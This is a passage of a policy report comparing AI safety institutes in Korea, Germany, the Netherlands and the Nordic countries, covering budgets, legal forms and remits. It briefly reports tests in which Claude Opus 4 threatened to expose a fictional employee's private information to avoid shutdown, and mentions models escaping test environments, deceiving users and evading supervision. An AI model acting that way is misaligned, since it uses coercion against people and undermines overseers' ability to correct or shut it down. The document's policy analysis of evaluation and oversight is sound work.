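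One objection is that this mission gives the institute a reason to be lenient with Korean companies. Suppose its evaluators find, two weeks before a Korean company launches a new model, that a simple trick gets the model to explain how to culture a dangerous virus. An adviser would tell the company privately and help fix the problem. But if the company wants to launch on time anyway, someone has to warn the ministry or the public. If the institute does so, it would harm a company it exists to support and might lose that company's cooperation in future tests.

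Kim's position can reasonably be defended. Foreign customers and regulators will look for flaws in Korean models whether or not the institute does, so a company benefits from finding them early at home. Kim hoped in 2024 that Korean law would be compatible with the EU AI Act, which would let a company prepare for both markets at once. A favourable report also helps an exporter only if buyers trust the institute that wrote it, so the institute's reports would soon lose their value to exporters if it became known for passing everything.

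This argument works best over several years, because a reputation for strictness takes time to build. A bad test result can delay a launch this month, and the company may care more about the launch. Kim's institute, like its older counterparts abroad, has no regulatory power and can't block a model, so publishing its findings becomes a more important way to influence one. A fixed rule on when to publish would protect its staff from having to choose between a company's interests and the public's.

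Kim has since put more emphasis on the public. In an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, shortly before the institute's second anniversary, he said that a state moving to an AI society must give people somewhere to take their new concerns. In September he had also described national safety institutes as objective state bodies whose evaluations could help governments decide whether to control a model, which is a more demanding role than helping exporters.

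### From a national competition to a frontier project

Korea has been funding its own large models since 2025 through the national AI foundation model project, a knockout competition in which the government lends GPUs to the teams that survive each round. A foundation model is a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. In August 2026, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced to the third stage, while Motif Technologies dropped out. The remaining teams will receive GPU time worth about 120 billion won over six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

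The August round awarded 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for user assessment. Safety was not scored separately, although the experts may have considered it. A safety score would have been an easy way to get the teams to compete on safety as well as performance, particularly as the government already had an institute that could do the testing.

The competition's original target was about 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, which became harder to reach as those models improved. Officials say the preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 changed their view of what Korea needed. They decided that spreading chips among rival teams was too slow. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the competition will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027, while a separate frontier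 project starts in March.

The frontier project is much larger, at 4.7 trillion won. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that about 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion is for training data. Participating companies will have to match the government's investment with private money. The government wants shares so that the public can benefit from any profits, and it may set up a special company to coordinate the project. The stated aim is a model that can compete with leading Chinese open-source models, which is more modest than overtaking the best American ones.

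Several experts doubt the plan. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave little reason to continue the older project. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to say exactly what it hopes to achieve and by when, because the frontier will move between 2026 and 2027. Choi's concern is serious because Korea has yet to choose the companies involved. A model trained on chips bought for 2027 will have to compete with whatever other developers have released by the time it is ready.

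### How much goes to safety

The science ministry's budget proposal for 2027 included 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust and 6.149 trillion for model development, computing and data, a ratio of 1 to 224. The safety figure covers evaluation, attack testing, work against deepfakes, and ethical assessments, so the institute can expect only part of it. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) attributes the figures to Lee Ju-hee, another lawmaker from the governing party. In 2024 the ratio was 1 to 36. Safety spending has grown since then, and the proposal would raise it by 36 percent in a year, but it would raise spending on performance and infrastructure by 116 percent.

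The Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December and left the ministry's AI total unchanged at 9.4 trillion won, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026).

The ratio of 1 to 224 is somewhat misleading because training a frontier model requires enormous numbers of chips, while a good evaluation team mainly needs skilled people and a moderate amount of computing power. The companies will presumably also spend some of the model money on safety. A more serious concern is that the institute is small even for testing alone. The frontier project's GPUs will cost about 385 million won each, so the institute's entire 2026 budget would buy 23. If its five servers hold eight chips each, which is typical, the institute now has 40. Setting aside 1 percent of the project's chips for independent testing would add 100 much faster ones.

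Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon argues that Korea should not slow down, because moderating the pace of AI makes less sense for a country that is still catching up than for a leading one, as 박 (2026) reports in *배경훈 부총리 "AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지"*. He says Korea should accelerate AI research and use but have brakes that work. The ministry is preparing a national AI safety plan, due in December 2026, with a working group of about 25 people from companies, public bodies and academia, according to 김 (2026) in *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표*. The plan will be a good test of Bae's argument, since Korea's current safeguards are largely six evaluators and a law with small fines.

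### If Korea gained a frontier lab

A successful frontier project would bring a Korean developer under Article 32 if the final threshold matches the draft. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days would require each of the 10,000 GPUs to sustain a little over 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second. Nvidia's newest chips should manage that, so one long training run could be enough to reach the threshold. The ministry would then enforce safety duties against a company in which the government holds shares.

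The institute could have much better access to a Korean lab's models. The lab would be nearby, work in the same language and need the government's money, so the government could make early testing a condition of its investment. Evaluators could start during training, when problems are easier for developers to fix. Early testing would be especially valuable if the lab released the model for anyone to download, as the Chinese developers it hopes to match have done, because the lab couldn't recall the model once people had copies.

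The institute's work would also be harder to replace. If Korea had a frontier model, the institute could well be the first outside body to examine it, and foreign governments might rely on its results. But six people could not do this job alone, and the new lab would compete for the same engineers, probably offering much higher salaries.

The conflict of interest would grow too. The same ministry would oversee both the project and the institute, and an unfavourable evaluation could delay a project that had cost the state trillions of won and lower the value of the state's shares. Separating the institute from ETRI, as Lee Jeong-heon proposes, would not remove this conflict if the ministry still set the institute's budget. Funding fixed for several years and a legal right to publish would do more to reduce it. The government could also write the institute's access to the model into the investment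 contract before buying any shares, when it has the most bargaining power.

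## Why did Germany found its institute only in 2026, and what is still undecided?

Germany and Korea signed the same statement at the Seoul summit, but Germany took 27 months to open its safety institute, while Korea took six. The German government probably waited because it expected the EU's AI Office to monitor frontier models and already funded a good deal of AI research at home. Anthropic's Claude Mythos made that position hard to defend in spring 2026. The government has announced no budget, staff number or permanent legal form for the new institute.

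### From Seoul to the National Security Council

The Seoul statement allowed Germany to wait before founding an institute. In July 2025, the federal government interpreted the statement loosely, telling parliament that the signatories had declared their intention to cooperate on safety research and that research programmes and supervisory authorities, not only safety institutes, could contribute (Bundesregierung, 2025). For the models themselves, the government relied on the AI Office and planned no national rules. The AI Office also looks out for unforeseen risks and reports to the member states.

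The same reply shows a weakness of this arrangement. Members of the far-right AfD had asked about tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional employee's private information to prevent its shutdown. The government answered that it had no further information on them. It named the *International AI Safety Report* as one of its sources on what models can do, but the 2025 edition had come out months before those tests. The ministry may just have been avoiding the question, but a government with its own testing team could have asked that team about the tests.

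Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, complained in March that nothing had happened in Germany since Seoul, and that Germany and Italy were the only signatories outside the international network. They argued mainly that the AI Office has no mandate for national security. Germany therefore depended on Washington and London to share their institutes' findings, and they might be least willing to do so when the findings touched their own interests. Even if they did share them, Germany would need someone in government who could judge the information. Leicht doubts that countries without a frontier developer can do much through regulation, but the institute he and Fox wanted would only do research and advise.

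German AI researchers called for an institute in an open letter at about the same time. Pralle and colleagues note that a group of researchers proposed a broader design in October 2025. This was probably the concept described in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* Its authors include Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), along with researchers at Oxford, Freiburg and CISPA, a large cybersecurity research centre in Saarbrücken.

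Domestic politics explains some of the delay. Olaf Scholz's coalition collapsed in November 2024, and Friedrich Merz's government took office in May 2025. The National Security Council, which eventually made the decision, has existed only since summer 2025, according to *Germany is reinforcing its digital defences* (Zinn, 2026). But the change of government can't explain why the council then took almost a year to act.

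Germany probably acted when it did because of the AI model Mythos. Wählisch traces the wider German interest in an institute to a public debate about whether attackers could use the model against the country's financial system. On 7 May 2026, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), a letter in parliament's lobby register, warned that models like Mythos could on their own carry out complex attacks on company networks. Its evidence came from tests by UK AISI, the only government body outside the United States involved in the model's release.

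The National Security Council, which Merz chairs, approved the institute on 8 June. It also agreed to review Germany's laws on emergency supplies and preparedness, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), so it was treating AI as one of several security problems. dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* reported that Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, said the next day that the institute should follow the British model and quickly test new models such as Mythos. By then, the researchers' concept had been available for months, and the ministries were already discussing an institute with the cybersecurity office. Mythos seems to have made the government want to announce a proposal it could otherwise have postponed.

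### The research centres Germany already had

Saarbrücken alone has DFKI, CISPA, a university with a strong computer science department and two Max Planck institutes. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity authority, has had an office on the university campus since 2021. According to Kühn (2025), in *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, the office has about 30 staff, with one unit for the security of AI and another for assessment methods and digital consumer protection. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence* says the office does basic research and develops test criteria and methods, partly because AI is now used in safety-relevant fields such as autonomous driving.

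The German Aerospace Center (DLR) even had an institute with almost the same name as the new one. DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security* lists research on secure data exchange, robust algorithms and protection of the whole computing system against attack. DLR's *Overcoming borders for safe AI* (2025) describes a visit the institute's staff made to Tokyo in October 2025 to agree on joint work with Japan's AI safety institute, almost a year before Germany had its own. They planned to link a German tool for checking data quality with Japanese tools for evaluating AI.

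Jonas Geiping leads a group on safety and efficiency in machine learning at the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, according to Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026). The Fraunhofer institutes do applied AI research for industry. DFKI's head, Antonio Krüger, represents Germany in the *International AI Safety Report*, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026).

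Much of the work at BSI and DLR helps engineers make a particular system reliable, such as the software a car uses to recognise pedestrians. Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities instead means finding out what a skilled, hostile user could get it to do, usually without knowing how the developer trained it. The skills overlap, since someone who knows how to fool an image recogniser has a good start on getting round a chatbot's safeguards. But none of these centres had the task of examining each important new model and telling ministers within days what it meant for Germany.

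The federal government told parliament that it spent about €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary projects on safe and ethical AI. This spending fell by about 16 percent in 2024, the year Germany signed the Seoul statement. The government also gave €50 million a year to five university AI centres, which do some research on safe and ethical AI along with much else.

Germany had so many centres that it was easy to believe it already had what it needed. These centres also made a new institute harder to design, because it needed a role that DFKI, CISPA and BSI did not already fill. Baum warned against building "another centre" that would add to the fragmentation. He wants the institute to be an umbrella for the existing centres, with links to industry, standards bodies, public authorities and frontier labs.

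### A "virtual" institute in two agencies

The institute began work in Berlin on 31 August 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). The digital and interior ministries share responsibility for it. The government calls the institute's core "virtual" because it draws on existing capacity at BSI and the Federal Network Agency, whose duties include regulating telecommunications and energy networks.

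According to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), BSI covers cybersecurity and the Network Agency covers safety more broadly. Both are examining leading models, especially their hacking capabilities and, increasingly, the risk that people lose control of powerful systems. The split may be hard to maintain. If an AI agent breaks out of its test environment by exploiting a software flaw, the flaw falls under BSI's remit and the agent's behaviour under the Network Agency's, but the same team would have to investigate both.

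This arrangement let Germany start quickly. In early August, about two months after the council's decision, a spokesperson for the digital ministry confirmed that the core was already working. BSI has also done AI security research for several years. The Network Agency's experience is mainly in supervising markets, so it probably has more to learn. Both agencies have enforcement powers, which could make developers reluctant to show them confidential information.

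The institute is supposed to evaluate models, analyse how AI affects Germany's security, advise the government and build up national expertise. Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) reports that the launch announcement gave no budget or number of posts, and that the two ministries did not answer a question about them. According to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), the government told parliament in late October that it would expand the institute step by step but had no concrete plans yet for its long-term organisation, staff or funding.

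The draft federal budget for 2027 may contain some money for the institute. Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026), an analysis by Germany's digital industry association, shows BSI's spending on specialist tasks rising by €58.4 million and its spending on IT equipment by €50.6 million. The combined increase of €109 million is more than anyone has proposed spending on the institute in a year. But BSI has many other new duties, and Bitkom notes that the plan doesn't show how the agency will divide the money.

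The institute has no known published evaluation of a model so far. According to the programme of the AI & Data Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026), senior officials from both agencies and a deputy director from UK AISI were due to discuss how to build it at a Berlin conference on 23 September. Three months is a short time for a new public body, and some early work may be confidential. But the British taskforce that became UK AISI moved faster, recruiting a team of leading researchers within its first eleven weeks.

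### A frontier laboratory or a wider remit?

The National Security Council seems to have had mainly cybersecurity in mind. The digital ministry has since announced a second phase with more topics and capacity. As Pralle and colleagues describe the plan, the institute will also assess the opportunities of advanced AI and pass security-relevant findings to companies and civil society. The government has not said what the limits of this wider remit will be.

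Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* argues for an institute with a narrow remit. The association wants it to study frontier models and report to ministries on the threats of offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics would stay with the bodies that already handle them.

Bitkom's best argument is that companies voluntarily give UK AISI access to unreleased models because its researchers are good enough to tell them something useful, and that this reputation attracts more good researchers. If a German institute also had to advise on recruitment software and hospital chatbots, it would spread a few specialists across many subjects and might not become excellent at any of them. Bitkom adds that a clear mission makes it easier to resist political pressure.

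Bitkom has its own interests here. It has more than 2,300 member companies, including nearly all the large global ones, and a research laboratory demands less of them than a body that examines how they use AI at work. OpenAI, whose models the institute would presumably test, also supports the project and registered its lobbying for it in *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026). Their support suggests that the companies expect the institute to work with them rather than supervise them, though it doesn't make Bitkom's argument wrong.

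Wählisch reports that DFKI researchers want a broader institute. It would also deal with ethical questions, data privacy and how people supervise AI, and would look at the systems that employers, hospitals, police forces and other public bodies use. The best argument for this is that most Germans will encounter AI in such settings. A hospital manager is less worried about whether a model can design a virus than about whether doctors will notice when it gets a dose wrong. Data protection and labour authorities can enforce the law in such cases, but they may lack people who can test a model, and if each hired its own, they would compete for the same few specialists. A shared institute could serve them all, which fits Baum's idea of a roof over existing bodies.

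Another argument for breadth is that no foreign institute is likely to study how German job centres or police forces use frontier models. UK AISI already tests these models for hacking, and the German institute will find it hard to add much to that work in its first years.

The institute has borrowed staff and no announced budget, so it probably has to start with a narrow remit. If it begins with ten subjects, its team may never learn to do the difficult tests well, and it can add subjects once that team is stable. Even a narrow remit needs careful drafting. Pralle and colleagues give the example of models trained on genomes, which could help someone design a dangerous pathogen although they are not general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. But a definition that includes every specialised model with some risk would soon overwhelm a small institute.

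The government also has to decide what happens after the institute finds a serious danger. Wählisch asks which authority could demand a correction, when the institute must involve BSI, the Network Agency or the AI Office, and when it should tell the public. If its testers discovered that a new model could take over the controls of a common type of water pump, BSI could warn the waterworks and the AI Office could order the developer to act, but the institute could do neither. Without an agreed procedure, the agencies may spend the first days working out who is responsible.

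### Paying for experts through a federal company

Wildberger wants world-class experts, but two rules limit their pay. Collective agreements set public employees' salaries by job grade. The *Besserstellungsverbot*, a ban on preferential treatment, generally stops bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. An engineer who leaves a frontier lab for a German agency would therefore earn roughly the same as other federal employees at the same grade. Pralle and colleagues cite the payroll company Rise, which reports that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists has risen by 45 percent since 2023.

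Fox and Leicht, Bitkom, and Pralle and colleagues all favour a limited company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government, modelled on SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk inventions. The task would stay with the state, but the company would carry it out and employ the staff under private law. Public-sector collective agreements would then not bind the company in the way they bind an authority.

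Setting up the institute as a company would not remove the ban on preferential treatment, because the institute would still depend on federal money. SPRIND, also a company, got around the ban through a special law passed in 2023. The law lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay more where there are compelling reasons, since legislators accepted that contract talks in a competitive field have to be quick and binding. SPRIND had already been running since 2019, so a company can exist for years before it gets this freedom. Bitkom therefore proposes that the cabinet decide soon to found the company, and that a law then exempt it from the ban and, later, give it access to classified information.

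Public bodies normally have to spend their money within the year or risk losing it, but the SPRIND act also lets SPRIND carry over up to 30 percent of its yearly federal funding. At €75 million a year, the same rule would let the institute carry over up to €22.5 million, for example if a supplier delivered its computers in February instead of November. The institute could also move the money to another approved purpose if a new model made its testing plans out of date.

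The government would keep a good deal of control. As the only shareholder, it would appoint the managing director, could issue instructions and would have extensive rights to information. Parliament would still vote on the funding and could change the law. But a minister could also use the right to give instructions to pressure the institute into softening or delaying an awkward finding. The company's articles could rule out instructions on scientific results, and Wählisch's call for freedom to publish inconvenient findings would be a good basis for such a clause. As a check on spending, Bitkom suggests that the government release money in stages as the institute hires suitably qualified people.

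Higher pay alone won't be enough. Bitkom expects the mission, quick decisions and technical quality to attract the best people, and wants the government to first hire a technical head with an international reputation. That person could be hard to find while the institute has no legal form of its own. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether Germany could create similar freedoms within a public authority. This would avoid the work of founding a company but would still require an exception to the pay rules.

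### The budget and the permanent site

Proposals for the institute's budget range from about €60 million to at least €75 million a year. Fox and Leicht suggested the lower figure, while Bitkom wants the higher one after an initial €100 million for the first two years. Both used British spending as a guide. Even the lower figure is more than seven times what the federal government spent on its safe and ethical AI projects in 2024.

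Germany has shown that it can find money on this scale. About two weeks after the institute opened, Germany promised LawZero €100 million, the same amount Bitkom wants for the institute's first two years. A grant to an existing organisation is much easier to arrange than a new public body with its own pay rules, and LawZero already had a research plan and a well-known leader. But the German government won't learn from LawZero's work whether new models are dangerous as they come out.

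The permanent site is also undecided. Saarland and Bavaria campaigned for the institute, and individual members of parliament proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. Saarland's premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered to pay the rent for a time. The government chose Berlin for the first phase to keep the staff close to the ministries. Saarland intends to campaign again for the second phase.

Pralle and colleagues favour staying in Berlin because the institute will have to brief several ministries at short notice and may handle classified material. The foreign intelligence service moved its headquarters there from Pullach, near Munich, for similar reasons. Saarbrücken already has DFKI, CISPA and BSI's AI units. If most of the institute's work turns out to be advice, Berlin is the better place. A large testing laboratory could do well in Saarbrücken, but its researchers would be several hours by train from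 the ministers who need their results.

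## How do the Netherlands and the Nordic countries organise AI safety research?

Wählisch's September 2026 list of countries with an AI safety institute did not include the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Finland or Iceland. Sweden came closest to founding one. A government commission proposed an institute in 2024, but the government left it out of its AI strategy. Norway has a research centre that tests models, but it is not a national institute. Public programmes in the region mostly deal with how well AI works in places such as hospitals and tax offices, and much less with what someone could do with a frontier model.

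| Country | Proposals for an institute or similar body | Closest existing body |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | AI Impact Institute (2025), advisory AI council (2026) | Data protection authority, for algorithms |
| Denmark | None known | Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society |
| Sweden | Institute for AI security (2024) | National Cybersecurity Centre |
| Norway | Research centre for AI safety and security (2024) | Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula |
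| Finland | None known | ELLIS Institute Finland, for basic research |
| Iceland | None known | None known |

### Dutch labs shared with companies and public bodies

Dutch universities do much of their research on trustworthy AI in labs that they share with companies or public bodies. The Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a national network, had 29 such labs when ROBUST, a ten-year programme under the University of Amsterdam, set out to add 17 more. According to AIhub's *ROBUST AI programme receives additional €25 million in funding* (2023), ROBUST's partners are 17 research institutions, 19 companies and 15 civil society organisations. The labs try to make AI systems more accurate, secure and transparent in areas such as healthcare, logistics, media, food and energy.

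ROBUST's budget is €87.3 million. The Dutch Research Council contributes €25 million and the economics ministry €7.5 million. Companies, universities and other partners provide the rest, almost two thirds of the budget. The programme planned to hire 85 doctoral researchers in 2023 and another 85 about five years later, or ten per lab in total. The second group can build on the first group's work, which is difficult under Canada's one-year grants.

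Company funding probably influences which questions researchers study, though. A logistics company has good reason to pay for research on why its planning software fails in bad weather, but not on whether a chatbot could help someone grow a virus. ROBUST's organisers must also have chosen their themes before most people had used a general-purpose chatbot, because its new funding was public by 10 January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's release.

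Some ICAI labs use a split-time doctorate called the "Dual PhD Model". At the AI Lab for Public Services, which joined the network in February, doctoral researchers often keep a job at a partner organisation and divide the week between that job and a university (ICAI, 2026). The lab's partners include the tax authority, the immigration service and several ministries.

This arrangement suits a country that worries about losing its researchers, because the student already has an employer at home. It also brings research into organisations where mistakes can do a lot of harm. In the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that scored applicants for risk. A researcher who works there two or three days a week is more likely to notice such a problem than one who has to request the data from outside. But an employee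 may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses the employer.

### Algorithm oversight and the call for an AI council

Dutch AI supervision has a similar focus on everyday use. The government wants existing regulators to oversee AI in the sectors they already know, according to NL Digital Government. For example, the financial markets authority and the central bank are to supervise high-risk AI in finance, according to *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement* by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has a role in areas that lack a designated regulator. It is also one of the bodies responsible for fundamental rights under the EU AI Act. Since 2023, it has had a unit that coordinates algorithm oversight among Dutch regulators.

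The AP might therefore investigate whether a welfare office's scoring system discriminates against immigrants, while the EU's AI Office is responsible for assessing whether a new model can plan a cyberattack.

The Dutch government has put considerable effort into this rights-based approach. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government (2025) listed a public register of algorithms, a method for assessing their effects on human rights, and early trials of the Council of Europe's similar method. It also pointed to the country's first place in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI. The register and assessment methods help a citizen or a court find out how an authority uses an algorithm, but they were not designed to uncover dangerous capabilities that even the developer may not know about.

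Some academics think the Dutch government still lacks good advice on AI. In January 2026, more than fifty professors and other experts signed a petition started by Marleen Huysman of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, calling for an independent AI council. They addressed it to Rianne Letschert, who was leading the talks to form a new coalition government. VU Amsterdam's *Broad coalition of experts calls on establishing an independent AI Council* (2026) describes a permanent council with a legal mandate to advise on legislation and policy. Its members would come from education, research and civil society. Companies could work with the council but not sit on it.

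Unlike a safety institute, the council would advise but not test anything. The petition suggests three subjects to start with: regulatory pressure on innovation, digital sovereignty, and AI's effects on the courts, healthcare and education. Frontier models are not among them, although the council could presumably cover them under its general task of advising on risks.

Parliament had already passed motions calling for such a council. The new government made its minister for the digital economy and digital sovereignty responsible for AI and algorithms, but this does not provide the independent advice that the petitioners wanted. In April, *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026), a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, still described a government-wide structure for AI as a challenge facing the country.

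Another group had proposed a research body a few months before the petition. Dutch News' *Experts call for billion-euro AI plan to keep NL competitive* (2025) reports that the group's plan included an AI Impact Institute. According to NL Times, the institute would bring together research on AI's social, economic and security effects. That would make it closer to a safety institute than the council would be. But the plan was mainly about competitiveness. One of its initiators, Michiel Bakker of MIT, worried that Dutch companies would come to depend on American models and then lose access to them.

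Within the Dutch government, the intelligence and security services have probably given frontier risks the most attention. In December 2024, the civilian and military intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator concluded that AI would probably strengthen nearly every existing threat to the country. Their analysis could help ministers set priorities, but outside researchers can't easily check or build on work that relies on secret sources.

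Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in 2023 to campaign for a halt to training more powerful models. The Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam tries to raise public awareness of human extinction risks, and has published surveys on how media coverage changes people's views. Both non-profits mainly try to influence voters and politicians, so they add more to public debate than to the country's ability to test models.

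### The institute Sweden left out of its strategy

Sweden had the most concrete proposal for an institute. The government's AI Commission presented its roadmap on 26 November 2024 and recommended an institute for AI security, according to DataGuidance. The institute would be a new public authority that carried out and directed research on AI risks, with a special fund for research elsewhere.

Two established research bodies opposed the proposal in June 2025. The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) agreed that AI safety was ultimately a task for public authorities but advised against creating a new one. FOI's *Remissvar gällande AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025) criticises the commission for not mentioning the agency's existing work on AI and security. It proposes expanding that work and giving FOI a leading role, together with the police, the armed forces and the intelligence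 agencies.

FOI also criticised the proposed fund because the institute would award research grants while doing its own research. A university team could therefore compete with the people who judged its application. FOI wanted bodies with experience of awarding grants, such as the Swedish Research Council, to manage the fund.

RISE, Sweden's national institute for applied research, thought a new institute would take too long to become useful. In its *Remissvar avseende AI-kommissionens slutbetänkande AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), RISE asked instead for a national programme of applied research. Universities, companies and public bodies would work together on practical problems and share a safety-focused test environment. RISE had already started an "AI alliance" for this purpose.

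RISE and FOI both stood to gain more work and probably more money from their alternatives. They were also right about some of the difficulties. But the German and Korean institutes opened within three months of their governments' decisions or plans because they could use staff from existing agencies. RISE's objection therefore applies mainly to a new authority that has to hire all its staff. Sweden could have put a small institute inside FOI, which would also have addressed much of FOI's criticism.

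The Government Offices of Sweden published *Sweden's AI Strategy* in February 2026. Its main goal is for Sweden to be among the world's top ten AI nations, and it includes no plan for a safety institute. It mentions existential risk once, in a passage about giving people better guidance on AI, where the government accepts that such concerns "need to be taken seriously". The strategy has much more on using AI in public services, defence and business.

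The *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy*, from the Government Offices of Sweden, includes measures that strengthen existing agencies. The government has told the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) to adapt its organisation so that it can study new technologies and their consequences for security. The privacy authority has more money for its regulatory sandbox, where public bodies can get help with legal questions about an AI system before they use it widely.

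In July 2026, the Swedish government told the National Cybersecurity Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency FRA, to coordinate and strengthen work on the cybersecurity issues raised by new AI models (Regeringskansliet, *Regeringen agerar för att stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet*, 2026). In September, the government announced plans for FRA and the armed forces to develop AI-supported cyber defences (Regeringskansliet, *Sveriges cybersäkerhet ska stärkas med AI*, 2026).

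This is close to what FOI had recommended, although FRA has the leading role. An intelligence agency can handle classified information and already employs people who understand hacking. But it normally keeps its methods secret, so Swedish universities and hospitals may learn little from its work. It is also unlikely to study why a model deceives its users or how to stop an AI agent from evading supervision.

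Sweden has many researchers who could work on AI safety. The Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP) is a large national research programme with its own graduate school, and most of its money comes from the private Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. The government is funding new clusters of excellence and doctoral schools for AI with at least SEK 100 million (about €9.4 million) a year, according to Hyperight's *Nordic AI Powerhouse*. Both support AI research in general, so their contribution to safety depends on what the researchers choose to study.

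The AI Commission also wanted more money for Cybercampus Sweden, a joint centre for cybersecurity research and education. RISE supported this proposal and noted that safe AI was one of the centre's priority programmes. RISE distinguished cybersecurity, which deals with break-ins and attacks, from AI safety, which also covers systems that cause harm without an attacker. Sweden's decisions in the summer of 2026 mainly addressed cybersecurity.

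### Norway's centre at Simula

Norway has a dedicated AI safety centre within Simula, a research organisation in Oslo. Simula established the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) in February 2026. Leon Moonen's group studies deliberate attacks, while Michael Riegler's studies unintended harm and whether systems are reliable (Simula, 2026). Simula's chief executive, Lillian Røstad, wants the centre to advise the authorities independently on national security. In Germany and Korea, the government gave this job to an institute, whereas CAISS still has to persuade the Norwegian authorities to listen to its advice.

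The idea took nearly two years to carry out. A 2024 list of outline proposals from Norway's research council, Forskningsrådet, included a "Norwegian Center for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security", which may have been an early version. Simula also won one of Norway's national AI research centres in 2025, for work on "sustainable, risk-averse and ethical AI". Safety was one of many topics in that programme. Forskningsrådet's *Research Centres for Artificial Intelligence (AI Centres)* mentions it, alongside energy use and inclusion, as something to consider in research on innovation.

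CAISS tests models with SimpleAudit, an open-source tool that imitates a persistent user. One AI model sends a realistic request, then over several turns rephrases it, insists, or appeals to the tested model's honesty. A second model scores the conversation. Simula's *State of AI in Norway* (2026) reports tests of 21 models in Norwegian situations, such as questions about welfare benefits, with each test run ten times per model. Under sustained pressure, even the strongest open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) gave a critically bad response about one time in five.

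Testing a model with a single question can be misleading, since many models in these tests began with a correct answer and changed it when the user insisted. The results are less useful for deciding whether a particular product is safe, because the scores only rank the models against each other, and a company or hospital would usually add filters and other safeguards. The scoring model can also make mistakes. But SimpleAudit runs locally, so a hospital could test its complete system without sending patient data to anyone.

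SimulaMet's *AI Safety* describes this focus on use as a deliberate choice, because most safety research takes place where companies build the models. CAISS has also done some work on frontier models that needed no special access. Its researchers studied the system cards (the developer's published safety reports) for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and compared them with earlier Anthropic cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. They concluded that organisations should not treat system cards as independent assurance. The conclusion is cautious, but a ministry without its own testers could benefit from a careful reading of these long technical documents.

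The Norwegian state has concentrated more on getting people to use AI. Its new body KI Norge, part of the national digitalisation agency, is meant to speed up adoption in business and government (Kragh, 2026, *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use*). The communications authority, Nkom, has an important role in supervising the EU rules in Norway, according to the Norwegian government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*. The AI safety strategy the government is preparing would be a natural place to give CAISS a formal task and steady funding, or to give the work to another body.

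### Denmark, Finland and a joint Nordic centre

Denmark's Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society is a single place where authorities and companies can get advice on using AI, according to the OECD's *Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2025). The centre also does independent research and monitors and evaluates generative AI in practice, so it may find, for example, that a chatbot gives citizens wrong tax advice. This work is very different from testing unreleased models for hacking or biological risks.

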